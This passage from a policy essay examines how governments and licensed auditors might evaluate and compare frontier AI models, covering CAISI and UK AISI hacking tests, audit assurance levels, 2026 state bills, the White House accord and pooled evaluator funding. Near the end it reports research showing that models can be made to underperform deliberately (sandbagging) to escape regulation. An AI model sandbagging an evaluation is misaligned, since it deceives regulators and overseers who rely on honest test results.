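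CAISI's choice of which comparisons to publish is a more lasting problem. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and American models appear in them as reference points. The 2026 results also compare two American rivals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all nine tests. CAISI drew no conclusion from this, and Opus 4.6 was not brand new, so the result doesn't settle which company was ahead. But it shows that a government agency can already run both companies' models through the same tests and publish the scores side by side. If CAISI did this whenever an American company launched a model, buyers would have much of the comparison they now lack.

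### Britain's institute and joint testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models for the government, and it names the models in some of its comparisons. In July 2026 it and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which the model gets a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. The other is a simulated company network. Breaking in takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

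Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The two institutes did not name the American models, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) could report only the American models' average score of 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi.

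In December AISI was more specific, saying that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, "matches the performance of Claude Mythos 5" on AISI's new simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anyone can download the Kimi model, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. AISI put the cost of a successful attack at about $42 for Kimi but gave no figure for Mythos. Here a government publicly compared two named companies' models, and the result was unwelcome for an American company. But the comparison covers only hacking, so a customer who wanted a model for anything else would learn little from it.

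Both institutes still depend on the companies for some of their access to models. In the July test they ran closed American models with safeguards turned off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. An American order of June 2026 created a way for national security agencies to see the models most capable of hacking before those models are released. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can decline to take part, and the order gives the government no power to block a launch.

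Joint testing by several governments might reduce suspicion of national bias. An international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the ten members did in them. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and the UK led, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the researchers found no record that it had run any models. Under this arrangement, most members would still have to trust the few that did the testing.

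### Standards, audits and licensed verifiers

Other proposals would leave the testing to private organizations and use public rules to set who may do it and how. The simplest is AEF-1, a 2025 standard for judging whether an outside evaluation was independent enough to believe. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need to be able to ask the model open-ended questions and should ideally see its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. AEF-1 would help a reader see that METR's later terms at Anthropic were better than its earlier ones. It does not specify which test to run, so two evaluations could both meet the standard and have no question in common.

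*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a fuller system. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential evidence, and judge its practices against regulations and industry standards. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels. At level 1, which is about the best that happens now, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 4 they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do a level 3 or 4 audit. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 for the leading ones in the near future.

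Many of the contributors work for organizations that already test AI companies, including METR. They know the practical obstacles well, though some of their employers would gain if audits became normal.

The idea with the most support among lawmakers is the independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. If an IVO approved a tutoring program built on a frontier model, its finding would not apply to the same model in a hospital, or to the next version of the tutor. They explicitly rule out findings about a developer or product brand in general. These limits are scientifically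 careful, but they exclude the general findings a buyer would need to decide whose model is best.

### The measures of 2026

Kalkar and colleagues list the state and federal measures as they stood in October 2026. SB 813, which California enacted in September, lets organizations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official status as an independent verification organization (IVO) if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. AI companies do not have to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

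Illinois went further in July with SB 315. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit of how they assess catastrophic risks. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, set up a voluntary pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against its risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it, which gives it a reason to volunteer.

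In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July, and it had not become law by October. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license the assessors and would override some state laws. Such a law could replace state requirements before they produce much.

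The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the president calling the accord "morally binding" and notes that its text leaves room for later legislation. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

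The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

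### What a public comparison would need

A public comparison of AI models needs five things. Testers must run the same tests on every model. They need equal access to each company and funding that no company can withdraw after a bad result. Someone must be required to publish all the scores, including the embarrassing ones. And the tests must be updated regularly, because models eventually score near the maximum on a fixed test or its questions leak.

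The table covers four of these. "None listed" means that Kalkar and colleagues' survey mentions no such rule.

| | Common tests | Equal access | Independent money | Regular renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Each verifier documents its own methods | Companies may decline | Verifiers must show independence | None listed |
| **Illinois SB 315** | None listed | Large frontier developers must take part | Auditors must be financially independent of frontier companies | New audit every year from 2028 |
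| **Connecticut pilot** | State sets the risk standards | Companies may decline | None listed | None listed |
| **FRONTIER AI Act (bill)** | CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards | Very large frontier developers would have to take part | None listed | New assessment every six months |
| **White House Accord** | Each company sets its own controls | Six companies volunteered | Each company hires its own auditor | No date for finishing an audit |

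The survey also lists no duty under any of the four laws and bills to publish scores that would let readers rank companies. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to creating a common test, because it would make assessments compulsory and have a federal agency write evaluation standards. But those standards could cover how to assess a company without requiring the same test for every company. Auditors could also reuse the previous year's questions in each annual audit.

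These gaps exist because most of the measures are meant to check whether one company manages its risks properly, and a ranking would do little for that purpose. Suppose companies X and Y both pass an Illinois audit, but X's model makes half as many mistakes as Y's when summarizing contracts. The audit would have served its purpose, since a bad summary is not a catastrophic risk, but a law firm that saw two passes would be no closer to choosing a model.

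An audit may not rank companies on safety either. If auditors check each company against its own promises, a company that promised a lot may fail while a rival that promised little passes with worse safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose also judging companies against outside standards, which would reduce this problem if the standards were demanding enough to distinguish safer companies from less safe ones.

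CAISI has most of what these laws leave out. It runs the same tests on different companies' models, doesn't depend on those companies for its budget, and has added new secret tests as old ones became saturated. But its instruction to publish applies to Chinese models, and it needs the companies' consent to test unreleased American ones.

### Who pays, and who picks the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues object to AI companies choosing and paying their own evaluators, as they do now. They point out that a similar arrangement failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, and investors trusted grades that did not reflect the risk.

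They propose a pooled fund instead. The law would require AI companies to pay a fee in advance, based on factors such as how many models a company has and how complex the assessment is. A fund administrator, controlled by neither the companies nor the IVOs, would invite bids, and each IVO would submit a plan of the tests it intends to run. A committee would check expertise, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices. The administrator would pay the winner for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of the results. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest, but could not choose a different one. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the first evaluator could veto.

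Where several IVOs qualify, Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation or competitive selection. A random draw would be even harder to manipulate. Suppose five evaluators of differing strictness have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of passing the same borderline model. A company that can choose will hire the first and have a 90% chance of passing, compared with 50% under a random draw. The draw also gives all five evaluators the same share of the business, which would go to the most lenient one if companies chose.

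Randomly assigning evaluators to companies would make evaluations more honest, but harder to compare unless the evaluators used a common test. With five evaluators, two companies would have a 20% chance of getting the same one. Otherwise, a difference between their results could come from the evaluators rather than their models. A public comparison would need either one evaluator to test every company or all the evaluators to include a shared set of tests.

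The precedents support some parts of this plan better than others. American public companies pay a compulsory fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but each company still chooses the firm that audits its books. Drug approval is a closer match. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and they cannot take a rejected drug to a more lenient agency. Voluntary funds are weaker. Meta put $130 million over six years into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

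### Objections and replies

Licensing and pooled funding would not prevent every kind of capture, where companies or a political faction gain control of the evaluators. Few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them move in the same professional and social circles as the developers' staff. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest over money and jobs, but they would do less about evaluators who share the developers' view of which risks matter.

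Kalkar and colleagues think this has already happened, because most of the measures focus on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only against an imminent danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The four researchers work at organizations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so a wider mandate would mean more work for people like them. But a customer choosing a model for ordinary work has the same complaint.

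Their solution would be expensive to build. Besides the IVOs and the fund, it needs bodies to license IVOs, certify individual evaluators, write standards, check that the tests are valid, and settle disputes about access. Most of these do not exist or have no such mandate yet. Supporters reply that the companies would pay, and that they profit from the products that create the risk. That does not settle whether there are enough qualified people to staff all these bodies. Much of this structure is also meant for handling confidential evidence. Running a common test on models that are already on sale requires far less of it, as Artificial Analysis and Epoch have shown.

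Delay is a harder problem. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a company would release about six models between one Illinois audit and the next. The first audit is also more than a year away. Under the federal bill's six-month cycle, a company would still release about three models between audits. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between full audits and findings that expire as soon as the facts behind them change. That would stop companies from advertising outdated results. But if audits could not keep up with releases, buyers would often have no valid result for the newest models, which they most want to compare.

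Supporters defend secrecy by arguing that companies will not open their records if everything becomes public. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and the licensing body would see the full report, and the public would get a short statement of the scope, the result and its limits. An evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding documents. But results that combine evidence from many evaluations would be anonymous, so readers could learn that a certain failure is common among frontier models without learning which companies' models have it.

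Results from a single official test would be easy to compare and publish, but a mistake in the test would affect everyone. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and five colleagues at the European Commission's research service, reviews about 110 studies of the flaws in benchmarks. It warns against trusting benchmarks too much just as the EU's AI Act is starting to rely on them. The act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, and the makers of those models have extra duties. A company may therefore want a low score, and the paper cites research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

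If the official score were also the one customers saw, a company that sandbagged would lose sales. But this would deter sandbagging only if the regulator and customers looked at the same abilities, and a company might be happy for its model to look harmless in biology while it advertised the model's coding. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. This makes an audit harder to prepare for, but it also means two companies could both pass after facing different tests.
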